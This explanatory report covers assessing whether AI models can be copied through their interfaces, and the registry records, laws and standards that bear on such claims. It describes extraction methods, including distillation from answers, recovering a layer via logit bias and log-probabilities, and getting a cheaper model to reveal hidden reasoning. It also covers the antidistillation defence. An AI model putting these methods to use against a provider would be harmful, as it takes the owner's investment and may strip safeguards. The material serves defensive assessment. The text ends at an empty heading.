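# Assessing whether an AI model can be extracted through its interface, and keeping registry records that support a security claim

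## What extraction is and what a model registry records

Model extraction is the recovery of an AI model's parameters or abilities by someone who can only send the model questions and read its answers. A model registry is an organisation's system of record for its models that records which versions exist, where each one came from, who approved it and where it runs. Security testers and record-keepers usually work separately, but a company needs both when it tells a customer or an auditor that outsiders cannot copy its model. The testers have to test that claim, and the record-keepers have to show which model was tested.

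### Weights, queries and log-probabilities

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a modest amount of code that does arithmetic with them. During training, a program sets the weights by repeatedly running examples through the model, measuring the error in its predictions, and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce that error. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US research organisation RAND, focuses on protecting weights because they hold the result of everything the developer paid for. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023. Someone who has the weight file needs only the model's architecture and the hardware to run it. Research know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes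 that it generally can't be isolated as a single digital artifact. Because a weight file is a single artifact, it can be stolen, and it can also be identified precisely.

Most owners keep the model file on servers they control and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send text and get text back. Each exchange is called a query. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The service uses these probabilities to pick the next token.

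Some interfaces return only the tokens the model chose. Others also return log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to particular tokens. A log-probability of zero means certainty, and lower values mean less likely tokens. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) gives an example from Google's interface, in which a model classifies a lukewarm sentence about a restaurant. The log-probabilities are -0.0214 for "Neutral", -4.8219 for "Positive" and -5.6293 for "Negative", or about 97.9%, 0.8% and 0.4%. From these numbers, a customer can learn that the model gave "Positive" about twice the probability of "Negative", which the word "Neutral" alone would not reveal. Google's interface could list up to 20 alternatives per token when Dong wrote, while OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes a limit of five.

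Such differences matter a good deal to someone copying the model. An interface profile records them by listing what users can send, what the provider does to the answer, and what users get back.

### How answers become a copy

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, break the process into three steps. The attacker writes prompts, sends them and stores the responses, then trains another model on the pairs. The model that answers is the teacher and the model that learns is the student. If $M$ is the teacher and $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the prompts, the attacker looks for the student $M'$ that minimises

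$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(M'(x_i),\, M(x_i)\big)$$

where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the student's output is from the teacher's. With text answers, the loss is usually low when the student gives high probability to the very tokens the teacher wrote. This is ordinary training. Only the origin of the answers is unusual.

Two budgets limit the attacker. The query budget is the total number of calls to the teacher, and the data budget is the number of distinct prompts the attacker has. The two differ when the attacker repeats prompts. For example, sending 10,000 prompts five times each to see how the answers vary takes 50,000 calls.

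Training one model, the student, on another's outputs is called distillation, and it is not improper in itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) distinguishes extraction from distillation by intent and legitimacy, and notes that many providers forbid distillation in their terms of service. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so a test of how well the student learns cannot show whether its trainer had permission. Attackers particularly want reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model writes while working towards an answer, because they give the student the method as well as the result. Many providers withhold traces for that reason.

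Recovering a model's actual parameters is a different and narrower task. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that it can be done for one layer, the last. That layer multiplies a list of $h$ internal numbers by a matrix to produce a score for each of $l$ tokens, and $h$ is much smaller than $l$ (at most 8,192 versus 32,000 in the LLaMA models). Every list of scores is therefore a combination of the same $h$ columns. Once an attacker has collected $h$ independent lists, each new list is a combination of earlier ones, so the attacker can find $h$, the model's width, by counting the independent lists. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the count stopped rising at 2,048, which is the true width.

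Commercial interfaces do not return full lists of scores. Some did let customers add a bias to chosen tokens and see the log-probabilities of the top few, and Carlini and colleagues used that combination to rebuild the full lists. For under $20, they recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, up to transformations that no query could distinguish. The rest of the network stayed hidden, and Zhao and colleagues judged complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters. An attacker can realistically hope only for a student model that behaves like the teacher.

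There are two common measures of how closely a student model behaves like its teacher. Agreement, also called fidelity, is the share of test inputs on which the student and teacher give the same answer, including mistakes. A student can do well on a task and still have low agreement if it is right where the teacher is wrong. Recovered share measures ability. It is how much the student's score improves after training on the teacher's answers, divided by the gap between the teacher's score and the student's score before that training. If the student scores 50 before training and 80 after, and the teacher scores 90, the recovered share is 30 out of 40, or 75%.

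### Weight theft and training-data recovery

A thief who copies the weight file has the model itself. RAND lists 38 ways to steal a model, including exploiting unpatched software, bribery and armed break-in, and only two of them reconstruct the model from its answers. RAND calls inferring a model's weights "extraction" and training a mimic "distillation". Zhao and colleagues use "extraction" for both, which is more convenient for an owner who has to defend one interface against either. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how feasible it is to infer the weights, with views ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

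Encryption and locked server rooms protect well against file theft, but they do almost nothing to stop a customer with a working account from extracting the model through its interface. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) reports that the campaign's operators manipulated their exchanges with the model, without breaking the company's encryption or compromising a database.

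Recovering training data harms a different party, usually a person whose details were in the dataset. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates two forms of it from model extraction. Data reconstruction recovers the content of records. Membership inference establishes only whether a given record was in the training set, but that alone can reveal a person's diagnosis if the set came from a study of patients with a rare disease. Terminology varies, and Zhao and colleagues count training-data recovery as a kind of model extraction.

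Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about a single record, protects against both forms of data recovery. NIST states that it gives no guarantee against model extraction, since its purpose is to protect the data. A vendor's differential-privacy certificate is therefore not evidence that a model resists copying.

### What the owner stands to lose

The most obvious loss is the developer's investment, because a copier skips much of the research and pays for queries instead. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, describes shorter development times and lower costs for the accused companies.

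Anthropic adds that illicit copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as its refusal to help with biological weapons. Anthropic has a commercial stake in this prediction, and its February post offers no tests of copied models to support it. The reasoning is sound, since an attacker who wants coding ability collects answers about code and has little reason to collect refusals, but only testing can show how much caution the copy picks up from those answers. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) made the milder complaint that copiers gain capabilities without building "proportionally robust safeguards".

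Another concern, supported by older experiments, is that an attacker can use a copy to rehearse attacks on the original. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces the research back to Tramèr and colleagues, who in 2016 extracted simple models such as decision trees from online services. A year later, Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute for an image classifier on the classifier's own outputs, then used it to craft altered images that would also fool the original. RAND's *Model Extraction* calls such copies "training ranges". The attacker can probe a copy with no usage limit and nobody watching the logs. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists further attacks that a copy makes easier to prepare, including attempts to recover private data. The concern applies to small companies too, because a fraud filter that cost little to train may still be worth copying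 to learn how to evade it.

### One model followed through a registry

Suppose a small insurer wants a model that sorts claims letters by urgency. In January an analyst exports 60,000 old letters to one file, along with the urgency that staff assigned to each. The analyst notes which system the letters came from, who exported them and when. Those notes are the dataset's provenance, the record of its origin. The insurer also downloads a small open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights) as a starting point, and records its provenance in the same way.

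An engineer trains the downloaded model on the letters and registers the resulting weight file as "claims-sorter". MLflow, an open-source registry tool, numbers the files registered under each name as version 1, version 2 and so on, and links each version to the training run that produced it. *Model management with MLflow*, a guide from the Norwegian energy company Equinor, suggests storing the dataset version, the training configuration and the commit ID, which identifies one exact state of the source code. Cloudera's *Registering and deploying a model using Model Registry* adds who created the model, when, and what changed afterwards. An auditor can trace the model's lineage by following the links from version 1 back to the training code, the letters and the downloaded parent model.

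If a registry identifies a file only by name, somebody can correct a few letters in the file and save it under the same name without the registry showing a change. A content hash, a short value computed from the file, would change even if only one comma in 60,000 letters did. The insurer stores hashes of the dataset, the parent model and the new weights. Its training system can then issue an attestation, a signed statement that the weight file with this hash came from this code and this data. Others can verify the signature and confirm that nobody has edited the statement since. They cannot tell whether the analyst recorded the right source in January, because a false record can also be hashed and signed.

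For deployment, MLflow lets a team attach an alias to a model version and move it later. Its documentation uses the alias "champion" for the version meant to handle live traffic. The insurer's software loads whichever version of claims-sorter has that alias, which in March is version 1. In April the engineer retrains the model on newer letters, registers the result as version 2 and moves the alias to it. Every letter then goes to the new model, although the insurer's software hasn't changed.

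### Proposals for a government register

In policy, "model registry" can also mean a central government database of AI models. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed that national governments keep such databases for frontier models, the most capable ones of their time. Developers would file an entry before public deployment and confirm or update it twice a year. An entry would cover the model's size; the computing power used in training; the amount, type and provenance of the training data; a high-level description of the architecture; test results; and the security protecting the model's key components.

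McKernon and colleagues argue largely by analogy. The United States keeps registers of food facilities, drugs and medical devices, and the European Union requires registration of any chemical made or imported in quantities above one tonne a year, while AI developers in 2024 mostly chose what to tell governments. A register would let officials see which models exist and which ones a rule applies to. McKernon and colleagues wanted no licences or mandatory standards attached to it, because they thought AI safety standards were too immature to enforce. They set the threshold for registration just above the models of the time and used size, computing power and training data as proxies for capability, because they considered the available capability tests inadequate.

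They also conceded the main objections, which are that a register full of architectures and data sources is itself worth stealing, that reporting takes staff time, and that developers have reasons to file late or vaguely. They therefore proposed confidentiality and minimal reporting. To put pressure on developers, they also proposed fines set as a percentage of turnover and a duty on business customers to use only registered models. The customer duty seems stronger than the fines, because an unregistered model would be hard to sell.

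Such a register would be too coarse to support a claim about extraction. McKernon and colleagues would let developers group models into families and maintain entries only for the most capable members. The insurer's engineer moved an alias in a moment, and a half-yearly filing about a model family would not show that change. Evidence about copying has to go in the internal registry, which records individual versions.

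### Tying a test result to a model

A resistance claim is a claim that a specified attacker cannot recover more than a specified amount of a model through a specified interface. Suppose the insurer commissions a test in March. The tester gets 50,000 calls, sees only the urgency label, and reaches a recovered share of 75%. The insurer then cannot claim that an attacker with the same access would recover less than 75%. It also cannot treat 75% as an upper limit, because a more skilful attacker might recover more, especially an adaptive attacker, who knows of a defence and changes method in response.

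Suppose that in April, version 2 replaces version 1, and the engineer also turns on log-probabilities for an internal dashboard but leaves them visible to outside users. The March figure no longer applies, because both the weights and the interface have changed. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive, so the original result also no longer described what customers could access.

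The March report must therefore include the content hash of the weights and the interface profile the tester faced. The insurer's registry must include a dated record of which hash the champion alias pointed to. If an auditor finds the same hash in both for the same weeks, and the profile matches, the auditor knows that the insurer tested the model it was running. The insurer has no test of the model it has served since April.

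## What laws, standards and certification schemes require

No law obliged the insurer to commission its March test. The European Union's AI Act covers attacks of this kind, but its security rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. Draft standards, US government guidelines and commercial certification schemes also cover them, but companies follow these by choice or because a customer insists. Most of these documents treat extraction as a threat, and most call for some record of where training data came from. They rarely specify how many queries a tester must send, what the tester should measure or what result counts as a pass.

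### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

Article 15 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity rules for high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring credit and pricing life or health insurance. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter "their use, outputs or performance". It also requires technical measures, "where appropriate", to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, "confidentiality attacks" and model flaws.

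Article 15 does not define a confidentiality attack. A provider would have only a weak argument that extraction falls outside the paragraph because copying a model does not alter its use, outputs or performance. An attack on confidentiality need not alter any of these, so on that reading the words would cover almost nothing. The phrase "where appropriate" gives a provider more latitude, since the Act has no figure for how well a measure against copying must work.

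Annex IV of the EU AI Act lists the technical documentation that a provider must write before putting a high-risk system on the market, and must then keep up to date. For the training datasets, the documentation must cover their "provenance, scope and main characteristics" and how the provider obtained, selected and labelled the data. It must also describe any pre-trained system from a third party, the cybersecurity measures and the tests, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

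The insurer's January notes would satisfy much of this, but Annex IV does not require a content hash. A provider can comply with a written description that fits several versions of a dataset, and an auditor could not link that description to the weights in service.

For most Annex III uses, the provider assesses its own system and declares that it conforms. For ten years afterwards, authorities can ask for the documentation. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor unless the provider has applied harmonised standards, which are European standards written to match a particular law.

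The Act puts most of these duties on the provider. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes the definitions. A company that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name is a provider, even if it is the only user. The insurer is therefore the provider of claims-sorter, but sorting letters by urgency is not on the Annex III list. If the insurer trained a model on the same letters to price life insurance, the high-risk duties would apply.

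The definition of "substantial modification" also bears on what happened in April. It covers a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If claims-sorter were high-risk, a retraining that the insurer had planned from the start might not count, but accidentally exposing log-probabilities to outside users could, because it weakens the protection that Article 15 requires.

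The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III uses shortly before they were due to start on 2 August 2026. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary from AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. The duties for Annex I products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One reason the legislators gave was the late preparation of the standards, from which providers were supposed to learn how to comply.

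Some Annex I products may get relief beyond the delay. The amended Act lets the Commission limit Article 15 and nearby articles where a product's own safety law already gives equal protection. The deadline for specifying those cases is 2 August 2027, according to Osborne Clarke's text. A medical-device maker that is planning its extraction tests now cannot be sure which rules will apply to them.

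### General-purpose models

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build products. They have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus did not postpone them.

The EU AI Act contains little on extraction. Article 55 requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a model and its physical infrastructure, but only if the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes that risk for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Its preamble mentions model theft but does not settle whether using a model's answers to train another model counts as theft. Under a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, signatories specify which threat actors their security should stop, which is a step towards a testable claim. The code's security measures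 concentrate on theft of the model's parameters.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document the type and origin of its training data, with some relief for open-source models, and must publish a summary of the training content. The Commission's template for that summary includes questions about synthetic data, including data produced through distillation, and about the models that generated it. A company that had trained a model on the outputs of a rival's model without permission would have to name the rival or publish a false summary. This provision is unusual because it requires evidence from the copier, while the other instruments rely on the owner of the model that might be copied. It applies only to companies that offer their models in the EU, and a company willing to break a rival's terms of service may also be willing to omit the information.

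### The draft standard behind Article 15

A harmonised standard could supply the detail that Article 15 lacks. Once the EU publishes a reference to the standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the provider complies unless they can show otherwise. The candidate for cybersecurity is prEN 18282, from a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC.

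The May draft of CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) defines confidentiality attacks to include extracting or reconstructing "model parameters, or proprietary system behaviour". A note lists model extraction, along with membership inference and model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model). According to a second note, such attacks "exploit observable system outputs, responses, or interfaces", which a customer with an account could do. The draft leaves conventional cybersecurity, including theft of the weight file through a hacked server, to other standards.

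The draft standard prEN 18282 organises its measures against confidentiality attacks under the five verbs of Article 15. Detection, for example, means identifying attacks or attempted attacks through monitoring, and control means limiting their consequences over time. Separate clauses cover confidentiality testing, the points in a system's life that trigger a new test, and documenting measures and tests. The draft leaves data governance to other standards, so it is unlikely to specify what a provider's dataset records must contain.

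According to its scope, prEN 18282 provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a given goal. If those criteria included a limit on what an extraction test may recover, the standard would be the first of these instruments to set a pass mark. The draft's layout gives little reason to expect such a limit. The clause on acceptance criteria takes up less than a page and has to cover every kind of attack from poisoning to extraction. The clause on confidentiality testing, where a query budget would naturally go, has no subsections, whereas the clause on testing with deceptive inputs includes one on what the attacker is assumed to know.

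Under the standard, a provider may also use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if it justifies them in its technical documentation. This is sensible because defences change every few months, but it means that two providers could both follow the standard after doing quite different amounts of testing.

CEN and CENELEC put the draft out for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote, from 15 May to 14 July 2026. In the draft's catalogue entry from the summer, they forecast publication on 12 January 2027. Until then the text remains a draft and, according to its cover, should not be referred to as a European Standard. The standard will create a presumption of conformity only after its reference is also published in the Official Journal. If that happened as soon as the standard was published, providers of Annex III systems would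 have almost eleven months to apply it.

CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted a temporary measure that lets some delayed AI standards skip the final formal vote after a positive enquiry, so the process may move faster than usual. Comments from the enquiry are then held for the next edition. If prEN 18282 takes that route, a national body's complaint about vague acceptance criteria would not change the first edition.

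### A published European baseline

Companies that want a finished European standard can use ETSI EN 304 223, dated December 2025, from the telecommunications standards body ETSI. It is based on a British government code of practice and sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems of all kinds. It is voluntary, and following it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

The ETSI document requires developers that offer an API to apply controls against attacks through it, such as a limit on the rate of access, which makes the model harder to reverse-engineer. It also recommends that developers evaluate whether a model's outputs let users reverse-engineer non-public aspects of the model or its training data. Among the published texts covered here, this recommendation comes closest to calling for an extraction test. ETSI does not specify the rate limit or the number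 of queries for the evaluation.

ETSI's provenance provisions require developers to record the sources of training data. They go further than Annex IV by also requiring developers to release cryptographic hashes of the model components they supply to others. Recipients can use these hashes to check that a component is authentic, as the insurer could have done when it downloaded its open-weight parent model in January.

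### NIST's taxonomy, profile and control overlays

In the United States, most of the relevant texts come from NIST, and most are drafts. The exception is AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), its latest final edition, came out in March 2025. It gives each type of attack an identifier that other documents can cite, and model extraction is NISTAML.031. On 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor that focuses on attacks on AI agents, with comments due by 18 December. A taxonomy gives testers and auditors a common vocabulary, but it doesn't set pass/fail criteria.

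NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (preliminary draft, December 2025) applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists outcomes that a security programme should achieve, and each organisation decides how far to pursue each one. A company can use the profile to find gaps in its programme, but it would still have to design its own extraction test.

The control overlays are closer to what an auditor needs. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. US federal agencies must use it for their information systems, and many companies adopt it voluntarily. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. In January 2026, NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline of the first AI overlay, which is for predictive AI. The outline's two example systems forecast machine failures and screen job applicants. The insurer's claims-sorter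 is also a predictive model.

A control called "Prevent Exfiltration" covers leaks of a deployed model's algorithms, data structures and training data "as a function of application usage". This is close to a definition of extraction, and the outline links the control to NISTAML.031. However, its testing advice addresses a different attack, in which an attacker plants data in a model to draw out more of its training data. A company could follow that advice without learning how well a student model can imitate its own.

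Another control calls for automated monitoring to detect unusual activity, which can indicate an attempt to extract information about the model. The organisation sets the alert thresholds. A control on vulnerability scanning requires scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals the organisation chooses. If the same schedule applied to extraction tests, the insurer would have had to test again in April.

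The outline has less on provenance. It lists two controls, "Provenance" and "Component Authenticity", as candidates for inclusion, but NIST has not yet adapted either to AI.

NIST planned to publish a full draft of this overlay by the end of June 2026, but in October the January outline was still the newest overlay text in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The project, formerly called COSAiS, was renamed COSIS after an executive order directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST plans to publish overlays for generative AI, AI developers and AI agents next, and to finish the series in 2027. The delay matters because the only detailed outline covers predictive models, while the extraction campaigns disclosed in 2026 targeted generative ones.

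### The White House memos and a House bill

The White House has treated extraction as a foreign policy matter. On 23 April 2026, its Office of Science and Technology Policy sent memorandum NSTM-4 to federal department and agency heads. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), the memorandum describes industrial-scale campaigns by foreign entities that used coordinated proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions). PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) quotes the memorandum's author, Michael Kratsios, as calling those entities "principally based in China". Kratsios promised that the administration would work with American AI companies to identify such activity. The joint NSA, CISA and FBI advisory later addressed the same subject.

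NSTM-4 is a message from one part of the government to the others, so it does not require developers to test their models. A presidential memo in June came slightly closer by directing officials, including the defence secretary and the director of the NSA, to work with companies on security protocols. Government Executive (2026) reported that the protocols should prevent advanced models from being "stolen, copied or compromised". If they included a standard test of copying, they could matter more than any of NIST's drafts, at least to developers that sell to the government.

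The day before NSTM-4, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) explains that the bill would mandate assessments of model extraction attacks, create a public list of the entities responsible and authorise sanctions against them. Security teams could misread the word "assessments", which in this bill refers to work that serves to identify attackers. Finding that someone attacked a model does not show how much of it they recovered.

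### Commercial certification

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. The matrix contains 243 controls in 18 domains and maps them to categories of threat, including model theft. It also covers data provenance and model integrity. Companies can assess themselves with a questionnaire or bring in an outside assessor. The matrix's auditing guidelines direct assessors to policies, records and evidence that a control operates. An assessor can therefore confirm that a company analyses attacks on its models without judging whether the results are good or bad.

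HITRUST, a US certification body with roots in health care, offers an AI security certification as an add-on to its general security assessments. An outside assessor examines the evidence, and HITRUST reviews the assessor's work before issuing a certificate. HITRUST scores each requirement and sets a minimum score for certification. The score reflects how fully the company has implemented a control, so a company could score well for limiting queries even if the limit were too high to hinder an attacker.

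HITRUST's 2025 draft also tied extraction to predictive models but not generative ones. That division was already out of date, because Carlini and colleagues had recovered the last layer of two commercial language models in 2024. Anyone relying on a HITRUST certificate for a language model should check whether the current requirements include extraction for generative models, and whether the assessor examined it.

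### Who sets the pass mark

The table sets out what each instrument requires and the evidence it accepts.

| Instrument | Force and dates | On extraction | On provenance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(5) and Annex IV | Binding on providers of high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | Measures against "confidentiality attacks", where appropriate | Origin and selection of training data | Technical documentation, mostly self-assessed |
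| AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Binding on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025 | Adequate cybersecurity, for systemic-risk models only | Type and origin of data; public summary | Documentation, supported by a voluntary code |
| CEN and CENELEC, prEN 18282 | Draft; publication forecast for 12 January 2027 | Names extraction; includes confidentiality testing | Data governance left to other standards | Records of measures and tests |
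| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published December 2025; voluntary | API controls; evaluation of outputs recommended | Data sources; hashes of supplied components | Documentation and security testing |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Final March 2025; draft successor November 2026 | Defines the attack | No requirement | None |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft December 2025; voluntary | General security outcomes | General supply-chain outcomes | The organisation's own profile |
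| NIST control overlay for predictive AI | Outline January 2026 | Leak prevention and monitoring | Two candidate controls | Assessment against organisation-defined values |
| NSTM-4 | Memo to federal agencies, 23 April 2026 | Campaigns by foreign entities | No duty on developers | None from developers |
| AI Controls Matrix | Voluntary; July 2025 | Model theft as a threat category | Data provenance controls | Questionnaire or outside assessment |
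| HITRUST AI security certification | Voluntary | Tied to predictive models in the 2025 draft | Set by the scheme's control requirements | Outside assessor, with a scored minimum |

The overlay outline comes closest to setting a pass mark for a model. Under its control on quality metrics, an organisation should not deploy a model that misses the organisation's own metrics, which can include resilience against known attacks. The insurer's March result of 75% would pass if the insurer set the maximum recovered share at 80%, but would fail if it set the maximum at 50%.

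There is a good reason to let organisations choose their own limits. Fifty thousand queries may be plenty to copy a model that returns one of a few urgency labels but far too few to copy a general-purpose language model, so a single number for both would be either trivial or impossible to meet. But a company that chooses its limit after seeing the test result can always set it just above that result. An auditor can rule this out only if the company recorded the limit, the query budget and the measure before the test began, with a date that nobody could have changed later.

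## Defining the attacker an assessment assumes

The insurer can't set a sensible limit on the recovered share until it has decided which attacker the limit applies to. Someone who can send claims-sorter only ten letters will learn almost nothing about it, but someone with 60,000 letters, no cap on calls and access to the log-probabilities could probably train a close copy of the same model. Calling the model "resistant to extraction" therefore means nothing unless the claim specifies the attacker. Testing laboratories have the same problem with safes, so they rate how many minutes a safe resists a stated set of tools.

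Researchers often don't define the attacker they assume. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that only a small fraction defined the attacker explicitly. For most of the others, they had to infer the attacker from the experiments. They then grouped the papers by what each attacker knew, reasoning that only attacks with the same starting knowledge can be compared fairly. The largest group had at most 11 papers.

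For language models, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) proposes that anyone who claims a defence works should state, at minimum, the attacker's query budget $Q$, data budget $D$ and interface profile $P$.

### The two budgets

$Q$ and $D$ are equal when an experimenter sends each prompt exactly once, but Libon and colleagues see no particular justification for tying them together. A provider's prices and rate limits restrict $Q$, and an attacker can raise it by paying for a higher tier or opening more accounts. $D$ depends on how many useful prompts the attacker can find or write. Anthropic describes variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, which takes work to increase both $Q$ and $D$.

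The insurer's March test had a $Q$ of 50,000, but nobody recorded $D$. A rival insurer with 50,000 old letters could get a label for each. An attacker with 500 letters could only use all 50,000 calls by sending each letter a hundred times, and if claims-sorter always gives the same letter the same label, 99 of the hundred calls for each letter would return nothing new.

### The interface profile

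The input side of $P$ covers everything a user can send or set: the prompt, sampling settings such as temperature (which controls how random the word choice is), earlier turns of the conversation and access to tools. Some interfaces also offer prefill, which lets the user write the start of the model's answer for the model to continue. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for getting structured data without a preamble and for keeping a model in character during role play. Anthropic has since disabled prefill on recent models, but DeepSeek still offered it when Libon and colleagues wrote.

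The next thing to specify is how the provider changes an answer before the user sees it, because each change affects how much an attacker gets from a call. A provider may filter or redact passages, cut off long answers, or replace the reasoning trace with a summary. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the GPT, Claude and Gemini interfaces replace the trace with a summary.

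The output side lists what reaches the user, which may include the answer, a trace or its summary, and log-probabilities. Few deployed models now expose log-probabilities, but a profile should record even their absence, so that a change like the insurer's in April can be detected.

Even routine-looking entries can matter, such as which models accept which blocks of reasoning. Several interfaces give the customer an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning to send back on the next turn. Javaheri and colleagues describe an attack in which someone passes that copy to a cheaper model from the same family and gets that model to write out the hidden reasoning. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, each Claude model reads its own blocks and those of only some other models.

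A provider can also have more than one profile at once. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the interface for Claude Fable 5.2 rejects a request if the customer has edited an earlier part of the conversation and then returns a later block of reasoning. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic applies this rule only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. A tester with a new account would miss whatever older accounts still allow, and an attacker could look for an older account.

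### How antidistillation sampling works

Libon and colleagues tried their framework on antidistillation sampling, a defence that Savani, Trockman and colleagues describe in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). The teacher model still answers questions, but the software shifts its word choices towards ones that should make a student model trained on its answers worse.

The owner doesn't know which student an attacker will train, so it uses a stand-in, a small model called the proxy. It measures the proxy's error on a task such as school mathematics and computes the direction in which a change to the proxy's weights would increase that error fastest. It then saves a second copy of the proxy, moved a tiny distance $\epsilon$ in that direction. At each step of an answer, both copies give a probability for every possible next token $t$, and the software computes a harm score:

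$$\hat\Delta(t) = \frac{\log p_{\text{worsened}}(t) - \log p_{\text{proxy}}(t)}{\epsilon}$$

The score is positive for tokens that are more probable under the worsened copy than under the original proxy. Measuring the harm directly would mean training the proxy for one step on each token in the vocabulary and repeating the mathematics test every time. Savani and colleagues found that, for very small steps, the damage done by training on a token is proportional to how much likelier the token becomes when the proxy gets worse, so two runs of the proxy give the scores for the whole vocabulary.

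The teacher then picks its next token with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{\log p_{\text{teacher}}(t)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(t)\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature and $\lambda$ is the strength of the defence. At $\lambda = 0$ the teacher behaves normally. As $\lambda$ rises, the answers become less useful to a copier and also less useful to customers.

The shift has the most effect when the teacher's top words have similar probabilities. Suppose the temperature is 1, the teacher gives one word a probability of 50% and another 45%, and the harm score multiplies the second word's weight by 1.22. The weights are then 50 and 55, so the second word is now more likely. If the probabilities were 95% and 5%, the same multiplier would raise the second word's probability only to about 6%.

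Strong settings visibly damage the teacher's output. Stray words appear at the start of paragraphs, and the teacher sometimes repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. In an example from Libon and colleagues, the teacher correctly calculated how many tennis balls a player had missed, then switched to winter weather in Wisconsin, and ended by writing the Chinese for "cricket bat" more than twenty times.

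### The result under the original attacker

Savani and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher, Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy and Llama-3.2-3B as the student. The proxy and the student came from different model families, which made the test fairer because a real owner would also have to guess which model an attacker would train.

Raising the temperature also makes a teacher's answers less useful for copying, because they become more random. In a comparison with antidistillation sampling, a temperature high enough to push the student below its accuracy before any distillation also cut the teacher's accuracy to about 20%. Antidistillation sampling had the same effect on the student while the teacher's accuracy was still 70%.

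Libon and colleagues repeated the work on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. They kept the original $D$ of 5,231 prompts, which is 70% of the training problems, and at first sent each prompt once, so $Q$ was also 5,231. They focused on settings that left the teacher at least 70% accurate, a loss of up to 20 percentage points, since few customers would accept a worse model. At the 70% limit, the student's accuracy fell by about 40%. A provider who saw only that result might reasonably think the defence worthwhile, because the copier loses about twice as much as the customer.

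### What a more capable attacker recovered

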